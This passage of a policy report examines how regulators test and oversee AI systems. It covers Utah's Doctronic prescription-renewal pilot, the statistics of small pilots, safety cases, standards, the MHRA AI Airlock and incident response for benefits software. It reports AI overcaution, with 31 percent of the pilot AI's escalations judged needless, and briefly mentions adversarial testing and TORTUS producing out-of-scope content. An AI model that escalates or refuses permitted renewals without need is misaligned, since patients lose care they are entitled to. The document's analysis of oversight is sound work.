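The Office has since made phase two harder to reach. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval. The old rule required 250 cases across all 192 drugs, an average of little more than one per drug, so the pilot could have left phase one before a doctor had reviewed any renewals for some of the riskier drugs.

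The new rule doesn't fully solve this. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, Daniel's blood pressure tablets are in the same group as about 40 other heart and cholesterol drugs, and a few popular statins could account for most of the 250 prescriptions.

### The first five months

In May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. When a first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97 percent of the time. Physicians judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

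For every 1,000 requests, those rates work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If the physicians reviewed only 100 recommended renewals, for example, an observed rate of 97 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 91 to 99 percent.

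The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may well have been conscientious, but Doctronic needs high agreement to reach the next phase. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If Daniel's ibuprofen never came up in the chat, the reviewer wouldn't know about it, and the case would count as an agreement.

The 97 percent figure is also generous because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could only raise it. If second physicians had also read the other 655 cases and objected to 5 percent of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86 percent of the recommended renewals.

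*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The AI may be about as good as a typical colleague, or doctors may differ a lot about renewals, in which case agreement is a poor measure of safety.

Utah set a stricter standard for a similar pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that standard. Doctronic's signed agreement lists its rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no number. The Office says a company that misses a benchmark can't advance, but without a number it is unclear what would count as a miss for Doctronic.

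The excess caution is less worrying. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Still, 87 in every 1,000 people had to see a doctor when the AI could have renewed their prescription.

The Utah Department of Commerce reported that, after about three months, no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

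### The Medical Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before pilots begin.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials also objected that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. They invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

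The reply is a good answer for phase one, when the AI could not send a renewal to a pharmacy by itself. It is weaker against the Board's main clinical point, that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because the state plans to stop having doctors make that assessment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

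The Board did not get its suspension, but the criticism had some effect. The Office set up a joint working group with the Board. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for other drugs, citing concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. Before renewing a blood thinner, for instance, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding and about painkillers such as ibuprofen, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days.

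In the memorandum, the Office also considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs Daniel collected, but a health record might show that his blood pressure has been rising for a year. The Office recommended that Doctronic instead ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined. A requirement would shut out many people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate and are among those the pilot is meant to help.

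That is a real drawback, but another of the Office's arguments is less convincing. The Office says the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a health record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

### Outside evaluators and the October pilots

By October 2026, Utah was relying less on the companies' own reviewers. It had begun a third-party evaluation of Doctronic and planned to have outsiders validate the company's data, though no results appear to be public yet. Evaluators approved by the Office will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the Office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain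 Health and others to test tools and report back.

The state announced three more pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that neither had begun by 8 October. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription. It can prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

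| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Physician reviews a sample | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients (possibly including the first 100), reviewed daily | Weekly | None reported |

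Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's but needs fewer supervised patients before it acts alone. The lower likely harm may justify this, since the wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Nolla's daily reviews are also useful. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for phase-two reviews, and a review two months into a 90-day prescription does the patient little good.

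Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Nolla produced this figure itself, as Doctronic did with its own.

### What a small pilot can and cannot detect

Suppose a pilot has 250 cases and nobody is harmed. If the cases are independent and each has a chance *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 1.2 percent. So, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 250 cases without harm are compatible with a system that harms as many as one patient in 83. At 20,000 renewals a year, that would be about 240 people.

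| Cases with no harm | Highest true rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same answers.

Even these limits are optimistic for Doctronic's first phase. Physicians approved each renewal, so a clean record shows only that the AI and the physicians were safe together. To predict how the AI would do alone, the state has to count the renewals that physicians stopped and work out what would have happened to those patients. Some harms also take longer to appear than the pilot has been running. The cases are not fully independent either, because many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If Daniel renews three drugs and forgets to mention the ibuprofen each time, he has repeated one mistake, which is little evidence about other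 patients.

A pass mark based on agreement can also give the wrong result when the sample is small. To exceed 98 percent on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would still pass about 13 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 99 percent would fail about 11 percent of the time.

Sampling is even worse at finding rare errors. Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three, renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 0.5 percent of them. A 5 percent sample contains 100 cases and has about a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including no errors. Six months of samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

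The state could find rare errors sooner by also reviewing every renewal in the riskiest groups, such as patients on blood thinners or several drugs at once.

### Britain's learner plates

The UK's National Commission also recommended staged authorisation, and the government accepted this in October along with the rest of the Commission's report. The plan would make stages part of how the MHRA, the national device regulator, authorises new AI models, whereas Utah suspends state rules for one company at a time, usually for a year. Healthcare Management compared the British plan to the L-plates that learner drivers put on their cars.

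The comparison with driving is useful because a learner has to satisfy an independent examiner, who watches them drive and can fail them, rather than just cover a certain number of miles. Utah's first agreement was closer to a mileage requirement, with the company's own employees keeping the records. The state has since brought in outsiders, and the MHRA could do so from the start.

Unlike a driver who has just passed a test, an AI system can change substantially overnight if the company replaces its software. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were too cautious. That may improve the system, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then describe an earlier, more cautious version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford,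 warned of a similar "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

### When should a system move up or down?

A sound rule for moving to the next stage would start with a limit on serious errors, which the regulator would set before the pilot begins. Suppose Utah allowed errors that could seriously injure the patient in at most 0.5 percent of renewals in a drug group. To show with 95 percent confidence that it met this limit, Doctronic would need about 600 reviewed renewals with no such error, or about 950 with one such error. The limit could be tighter for blood thinners and looser for vitamins.

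Those renewals should come from one version of the software and a group of drugs with similar risks, so that 250 easy statin renewals can't be used to justify moving Daniel's blood pressure tablets to the next stage. The reviewers should not work for the company and should reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. For some patients, they should also phone and take a fresh medical history, which is the only way to find out what the chatbot failed to ask. The regulator should then wait at least one full prescription period, 90 days in Daniel's case, to see whether anyone is harmed.

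Moving back down should require less proof, because an unnecessary return to full review costs some doctors' time, while a delay can injure patients. The rule could set triggers in advance:

- If the AI may have caused a serious injury, doctors approve every renewal in that drug group until someone has investigated.
- If reviewers find three or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 200, the group goes back to full review.
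- If the company changes the model or the questions in a way that could affect safety, the affected drugs return to the first stage.
- If reviews or monthly reports fall behind, the system takes no new patients until the company catches up.

The second trigger would cause some false alarms. If the true error rate is an acceptable 0.5 percent, three or more errors would turn up by chance in about 8 percent of months. If the rate rises to 2 percent, the trigger would have about a 76 percent chance of catching it each month.

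Doctronic's signed agreement has no triggers like these. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also amend the safety protocol or cancel the pilot. Canceling would leave patients who rely on the service looking for a doctor, so officials might hesitate to do it over a handful of errors. They could much more readily return one drug group to full review.

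Such a rule would make pilots slower and more expensive. Doctronic's founders argue, in a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, that an AI consultation costs a few dollars today and will cost pennies in a few years. A doctor's review of every case would remove much of that saving, but the extra work is finite. If a careful independent review takes 15 minutes, 600 of them take 150 hours. Nine drug groups would take 1,350 hours, or most of one doctor's working year, which seems reasonable for a system that might go on to renew prescriptions for a whole state.

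## What evidence shows that oversight works?

The most direct evidence that oversight works comes from testing whether a system's usual supervisors catch known errors it makes on an ordinary working day. Reviewing 600 of Doctronic's renewals would show Utah how often the AI makes a serious error, but not whether a doctor would notice one or how fast anyone could stop the system. Regulators, auditors and buyers need evidence on all three, but suppliers more often offer certificates and plans, which mostly describe how an organisation works and contain few results.

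### What to ask for, and what each item proves

A hazard log lists the ways a system could contribute to harm. Each entry gives the cause, likelihood and severity of the harm, the measures that control it and the person responsible. At Ruth's agency, one entry might be that the software mistakes late holiday pay for undeclared work, with an officer's check of the payment code as the control. The entry shows that someone thought of the problem but not that officers check the code, so an auditor should ask for a test result for each control.

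The agency can't simply copy its supplier's log. Reed and colleagues explain that companies in an AI supply chain often don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's.

Testers need to report results separately for each patient or claimant group, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. Suppose a company tests a skin cancer tool on 1,000 cancers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. If the tool finds 96 percent of the cancers on light skin and 70 percent of those on dark skin, its overall rate is still almost 95 percent. Because the 70 percent comes from only 50 cancers, the true rate for dark skin could be anywhere from about 55 to 82 percent.

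Usability tests show whether the people who will supervise the system can work its controls and understand its output. For medical devices, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A problem that affects one user in five has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, so a test of this size is good at finding problems such as a confusing button. However, it gives only a rough estimate of how many errors people catch. If 12 of 15 participants spot a planted mistake, the share of all users who would spot it could be anywhere from 52 to 96 percent.

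Records of overrides and escalations show how often staff disagree with the system. A low rate of disagreement proves little until experienced caseworkers decide a sample of the approved cases again without seeing the system's output.

A decision log should hold the data the system used, the software version, the output, every action that followed and the name of anyone who reviewed the decision. A good check is to pick a refusal from five months ago and ask the agency to reconstruct it. The log should include the payroll line because, as Reed and colleagues warn, a language model will give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Buyers should ask how long the agency keeps its logs. The EU AI Act will require at least six months, but the lawsuit over MiDAS took seven years to settle.

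A monitoring plan states what the organisation will measure after launch, how often, and which results will trigger action. Until data arrive, the plan is evidence only of what the organisation intends. The MHRA found in its AI Airlock test programme that the hard part is choosing the threshold for action. For example, if a clinic uses a tool for a rare eye disease on 20 patients a year, the tool might normally be wrong about two of them. Four errors in a year could mean that the error rate has doubled, but four or more would occur in about 13 percent of years even if the error rate had not changed.

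A change plan, like those the FDA authorises, sets out the tests each update must pass. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes one for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. An update cannot go ahead if it misses a threshold on the measures that staff also track in normal use, such as how often the tool invents content.

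Even a careful plan leaves some cases unclear. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* discusses whether a plan could cover replacing one version of a language model with a later one, such as Claude 3.7 with 4.6. According to the MHRA's report, the change could be minor or major, depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in a similar way.

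### A safety case for an AI that decides benefit claims

A safety case arranges this evidence into an argument, so readers can see which claim each item supports. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose Ruth's agency wants its software to pay clear claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to an officer. Its top claim could be that, of every 10,000 people the software proposes to refuse, no more than 100 will go without money they are owed for more than 14 days. The agency can test this claim, whereas "the system is safe" is too vague to test. The claim holds only under stated conditions, such as that no officer handles more than 60 cases a day and that the benefit rules stay the same.

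| Sub-claim | Evidence | People still facing a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of proposed refusals are wrong, overall and in each claimant group | Independent caseworkers decide a random sample again | 400 |
| Officers catch at least 60% of the wrong refusals before payments stop | Planted errors, mixed into officers' ordinary work | 160 |
| The agency reverses at least half of the rest within 14 days | A check on random refusals two weeks later, and timed drills of the appeal process | 80 |

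If all three sub-claims are true, at most 80 people go without their money for more than two weeks, which is under the limit of 100. Each sub-claim needs enough data to support it. For example, to support the 4 percent limit for one claimant group at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the agency would need a random sample of 74 refusals from that group with no errors, or a larger sample with a few errors.

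The weakest sub-claim is the officers' 60 percent catch rate. In the experiments on human overseers, people mostly caught between a fifth and two thirds of errors, so 60 percent is optimistic. The top claim holds only if officers catch at least half of the wrong refusals. If they catch 30 percent, 280 wrong refusals get past them and 140 people are still without money after two weeks, even if the other two sub-claims are true.

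If officers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, that supports a true catch rate of at least 61 percent, but only for errors that resemble the planted ones. Staff tend to plant mistakes they already know about, so they would not have planted a holiday pay error before someone noticed that problem. The agency could reduce this weakness by testing officers with real refusals that tribunals or independent caseworkers found to be wrong.

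The argument also stops applying when its conditions are not met. If a factory closure raises each officer's workload to 100 cases a day, the test at 60 cases a day no longer supports the 60 percent figure. The agency would then have to hold back refusals until it has more officers, or repeat the test at the higher workload.

### What the main standards certify

| Standard | What it covers | Who checks | What it leaves open |
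|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Whether any particular product is safe |
| ISO 14971 | How a manufacturer identifies and controls a device's risks | The device's assessor, where it needs one | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62366-1 | How a manufacturer designs and tests a device for its users | The device's assessor, where it needs one | What share of errors users must catch |
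| DCB0129 | The manufacturer's clinical safety work on health software in England | The manufacturer's own clinical safety officer | Whether the hospital uses it safely |
| DCB0160 | The same work by the organisation that uses the software | That organisation's clinical safety officer | Whether an outsider would agree |
| AMLAS, the York method | A safety case for a machine learning component | Whoever reads the case | Whether staff can supervise the component |

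An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest of these to misread. It shows that an auditor found policies, named roles and a process for reviewing risks in the part of its business the organisation chose to include. A company could hold the certificate and still sell software that refuses everyone with late holiday pay. A separate standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025.

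ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after sale. It ranks safer design as the best way to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings or training. A chatbot that always asks Daniel about painkillers therefore ranks above a leaflet that advises doctors to ask. But the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a buyer should read those criteria as well as the conclusion.

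IEC 62366-1 comes closest of the six to testing oversight, because it requires manufacturers to watch users handle situations where a mistake could cause harm. The UK's National Commission recommended that the MHRA guide manufacturers on such human factors when they design and test AI devices. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, welcomed the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

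DCB0129 and DCB0160 are legal requirements for health software in England. Each calls for a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A clinic that used Daniel's chatbot would have to write a safety case about its own doctors and queue, which the chatbot's maker could not do for it. Benefits agencies seem to have no equivalent duty.

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021. It guides a team through a machine learning model's safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, and shows how to argue at each stage that the evidence is good enough. It would prompt Ruth's agency to check early whether the training data contained enough claims with holiday pay. It covers the model rather than the officers, so it could support the 4 percent sub-claim but not the 60 percent one.

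None of the six sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. That may be sensible, because the right figure depends on how often the system errs and how much harm an error does. Without a minimum, however, a full set of certificates doesn't show that officers catch any errors.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out broad requirements and relies on standards for the technical detail. For example, *Standardised bias?* explains that Article 10 gives important principles on bias but leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. The main ones are CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee.

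A provider doesn't have to follow these standards, but doing so has a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

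Only EN 18286, on quality management, has reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October. The standard helps a provider show that it controls and documents its work, as Article 17 of the Act requires. It doesn't cover how an official should be able to stop a system.

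The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight are still drafts. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists them as three parts of prEN 18229, along with unfinished standards on risk management, bias, cybersecurity and data quality. The logging part went out for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). A separate international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is expected to be published in June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

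The draft on human oversight in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) goes well beyond the wording of Article 14. Its topics include how much time a person has to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, how to deal with overloaded overseers and how to test for automation bias. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. The clause on reversal could matter most for agents, whose linked actions Article 14 does not address.

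The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval has no separate heading outside the part on remote biometric identification. This suggests that the standard will not push benefits agencies to have a person approve each refusal.

DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments on the draft until 7 October, and no result appears to be public yet. The comments may not affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI Act standards to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well, and defers any comments from it to the next version. This saves time but could leave a known flaw in the edition that providers use in December 2027.

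Outsiders also find it hard to see how the drafters reach their decisions. On 27 November 2026, the EU Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is also due late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the deadline is 2 September 2027, which gives providers of benefits software three months to use it.

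### Who assesses a high-risk system?

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, someone has to check it against the Act. Under self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider examines its own quality system and technical documents and signs a declaration. Under outside assessment, an independent "notified body" examines them and can ask for more tests. Article 43 determines which route applies:

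| Public-sector use | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Eligibility for benefits or healthcare services | The provider |
| Priority of emergency calls | The provider |
| Hiring, school admissions and exam marking | The provider |
| Police, asylum and court uses without biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric identification or emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully follows harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
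| Medical devices that need outside assessment under device law | A notified body |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

No outsider has to examine the software that decides Ruth's claim before the agency switches it on, while Daniel's chatbot would probably need an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside certifier. According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers limited the role of outside certifiers at first because they have little experience with AI beyond regulated products. That was reasonable when they wrote the law, but it means that benefits software will get the lighter check even though it contributed to some of the worst failures on record.

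Neither route examines the agency's officers. A notified body may confirm that a system has a working override, but it doesn't visit the agency to check whether officers have time to use it. An agency that wants evidence of this has to commission it.

### What the AI Airlock has found

The AI Airlock lets the MHRA and companies work through regulatory problems before the MHRA writes rules about them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four case studies from the first year. The MHRA chose seven of 51 applicants for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026.

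One of the seven was TORTUS, which writes up clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its maker tested two safeguards, first in a simulation and then on real consultations. A filter that removes invented content worked in both. A guardrail against people who try to manipulate the system worked well in the simulation but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. A buyer who had seen only the simulation would have overestimated how much the guardrail helped patients.

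TORTUS also produced content outside its intended purpose, such as material that could influence a diagnosis. About 39 percent of real notes showed signs of this without active guardrails, compared with 20 percent with them. Disclaimers did not prevent such content.

TORTUS reached a precision of 98.9 percent, and people at the MHRA's workshops expected clinicians to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. The MHRA's main lesson about oversight was therefore that it may be inadequate to treat human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. Nobody measured whether clinicians' checking declined, but the expectation fits the experiments in which people overlooked rare errors. Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* reports that the pilot also pointed to a need to monitor over-reliance.

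Manufacturers could watch for a decline in review quality by tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. These measures are easy to collect but indirect, since a clinician can leave a page open for two minutes without reading it. A fall from 90 seconds per review to 15 would be a good reason to run a test with planted errors.

DeepX Health, which makes a skin lesion tool, asked whether a change plan could reduce clinicians' confirmation of results in stages. The MHRA responded cautiously that removing the clinician may not change the software, but it can change the risk, the device's class and the assumptions behind its original approval. Safe Summarisation showed that having one language model grade another's output is not enough on its own.

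The Airlock's evidence has limits. The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but the companies carried out all the testing and analysis, according to the regulator's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The sample was also small, at seven products. Participants complained most consistently that the programme had not yet produced clear guidance. One of the MHRA's recommendations to itself is to produce guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and how to tell when it stops being effective.

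The third phase opened for applications on 6 October 2026, with £3.6 million over three years. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, it will focus on monitoring after launch and oversight throughout a device's life, and academics can apply as well as manufacturers. The MHRA has not yet named the participants. Technical experts from the second phase thought tests should run for six to 12 months, so results seem unlikely before mid-2027.

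### Does assurance become paperwork?

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the more general criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

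An agency could do the same without lying or falsifying any document in its safety case. It could run its planted-error test in a quiet week, with its best officers and obvious errors, and report a catch rate of 90 percent.

The people who write a safety case can't choose the results of independent tests or tests on live data. TORTUS's guardrail looked effective until its maker tried it on real consultations, and the weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model became clear when researchers outside Epic tested it.

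But collecting live data can become a formality too. Counting only successful appeals as errors, for example, would understate how often the system is wrong. Someone also has to read the figures, and the MHRA's report advises the regulator to make sure it has enough staff for the extra monitoring. An independent test goes out of date when the provider changes the model. On balance the reply seems right, provided that outsiders choose the cases and the agency decides beforehand what it will do about a bad result.

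Ruth's agency could arrange this by having outside caseworkers re-decide 600 randomly chosen refusals every quarter, which would take a modest 300 hours at half an hour each. If the safety case is correct, they should find about 10 wrong refusals. The agency could commit in advance to suspending new refusals and retesting its officers if the caseworkers find 16 or more. Even with a correct safety case, they would find that many by chance in about 4 percent of quarters. If the officers' catch rate had fallen to 20 percent, the check would detect this in about four quarters out of five.

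## What should happen when the system goes wrong?

When an AI system makes harmful decisions, the organisation using it has to stop the harm, keep the service running, find everyone affected and correct their cases. Switching the system off may stop the harm, but it doesn't do the rest. For example, if Ruth's agency suspends new refusals after a bad quarterly check, the people it has already refused still have no money.

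### Nine days of wrong refusals

Suppose the agency has come to trust its software and lets it refuse claims without an officer. The software handles 8,000 claims a day and refuses about 800. One Monday, the supplier replaces the language model that reads payroll notes. The new model mistakes late holiday pay for wages in about four out of five valid claims that include such pay, so the software now refuses 920 claims a day, including Ruth's. This 15 percent rise doesn't set off the agency's alarm, which requires a rise of 25 percent. On the ninth working day, a welfare adviser phones to say that three clients have lost their benefit over holiday pay.

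| Step | Who acts | Authority they need | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Duty manager | To declare an incident on suspicion | One hour from the call |
| Judge severity | Duty manager, who appoints an incident lead | To call in staff and the supplier | The same hour |
| Contain | Incident lead, with an engineer | To hold all refusals without asking a director | The same hour |
| Keep evidence | Engineer | To copy logs and make the supplier keep its own | The same day, before any roll-back |
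| Switch to the fallback | Head of operations | To move staff and pay claimants provisionally | The next morning |
| Find everyone affected | Data staff and caseworkers | To search every decision, including older ones | First estimate in a day, full list in a week |
| Put decisions right | Benefits officers | To reverse a refusal without an appeal | Two working days from finding the person |
| Investigate | Someone outside the team and the supplier | To interview staff and see the supplier's tests | Starts within a week |
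| Return to service | The senior official responsible for the service | To restore automatic refusals | No date, only conditions |

These time limits are suggestions for this example. (The next section covers the legal deadlines for telling regulators.)

### How AI incidents differ from ordinary IT failures

Most guidance on incident response is about attacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers only cybersecurity events. It would apply if a criminal had tampered with the agency's update, but not if a supplier had installed a bad update with permission. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, counts declining accuracy and bias as AI incidents in its *AI Incident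 Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), but most of the framework's detailed advice also concerns attacks.

NIST has started to address this gap. In the workshop presentation *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, and asked whether existing guidance is sufficient. They proposed separate recommendations for harm caused by AI, with a focus on national security and public safety. A benefits agency may therefore have to keep adapting the cybersecurity steps on its own. The steps transfer fairly well, but four features of AI make them harder to carry out.

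An AI failure may have no clear fault, whereas an engineer can usually find the broken part in a failed server. For example, after one of its models misbehaved in a cybersecurity test, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and "could not identify a single root cause".

Staff may also be unable to reproduce the failure. CoSAI warns that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output each time from the same input. If an engineer reruns Ruth's claim once, there is about a one in five chance that the software accepts it, and the engineer may conclude that nothing is wrong. Ten runs would almost certainly show the problem.

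The supplier controls the model, so the agency can't inspect or repair it. The agency may not even know about limitations the developer has already found.

Finally, the harm is harder to notice because it is spread across many places. A thousand wrong refusals across a country reach the call centre as scattered complaints, and each clerk may hear only one. An outage that turned away a thousand people at one office would be obvious within minutes.

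### Detecting the fault sooner

About 160 claims a day include late holiday pay. The software used to refuse 10 of these and now refuses 130, so each day of delay adds another 120 wrong refusals. The agency had the data to notice this on the first day, but the rise barely changes the total number of refusals. Alarms should therefore track groups of similar claims as well as the total, though this works only for groups that somebody has thought to define.

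Random checks do not depend on anyone guessing the right group. The agency already has outside caseworkers decide 600 refusals again every quarter. If they reviewed about nine each working day instead of all 600 at the end of the quarter, the first day's batch would have a 71 percent chance of including at least one holiday pay error (1 − 0.87⁹). By the end of the second day, they would have a 70 percent chance of having seen at least two, which should be enough for someone to ask what had changed on Monday.

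Outsiders may still notice a problem first. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving third parties a way to report possible incidents and taking their reports seriously. For the welfare adviser, this means a phone number that reaches the duty manager instead of the general complaints queue. Nelson and colleagues add that a service provider may spot a problem before its customers do, because it can compare events across customers. If another agency complained about the same model on the second day, the supplier should have told Ruth's agency that day, and the contract should require such notice.

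### Judging severity and stopping the harm

CoSAI recommends judging an incident by its severity, reach, regulatory exposure and effect on the people served. Nelson and colleagues add how recoverable the damage is, and advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. The duty manager has only three complaints, but the daily totals give a first estimate of 120 extra refusals a day for nine days, or 1,080 people. The fault is still active and people are losing their income, so the manager should treat this as an incident of the highest severity before anyone has confirmed the cause.

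The guides don't settle who may stop the system. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff advise. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may reserve decisions about shutting down critical services. Either arrangement can work if the policy names the person in advance. If staff had to spend an hour looking for a director, the system would make about 15 more wrong refusals.

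The agency could divide the authority according to how much disruption each action would cause. The incident lead could hold refusals immediately, so that no refusal letters go out and existing payments continue. Only a director could switch off the whole service, because that would also delay money for the roughly 7,000 people whose claims the software approves each day.

A hold is temporary, since claimants need an answer. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. Without an end date, held claims could become a second backlog that nobody is responsible for.

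### Keeping the evidence

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, because containing an incident can destroy evidence. If the agency followed this literally, the software would keep refusing people while an engineer copied files. The agency can hold the letters first, since that destroys no evidence, and then make the copies before rolling back to the old model.

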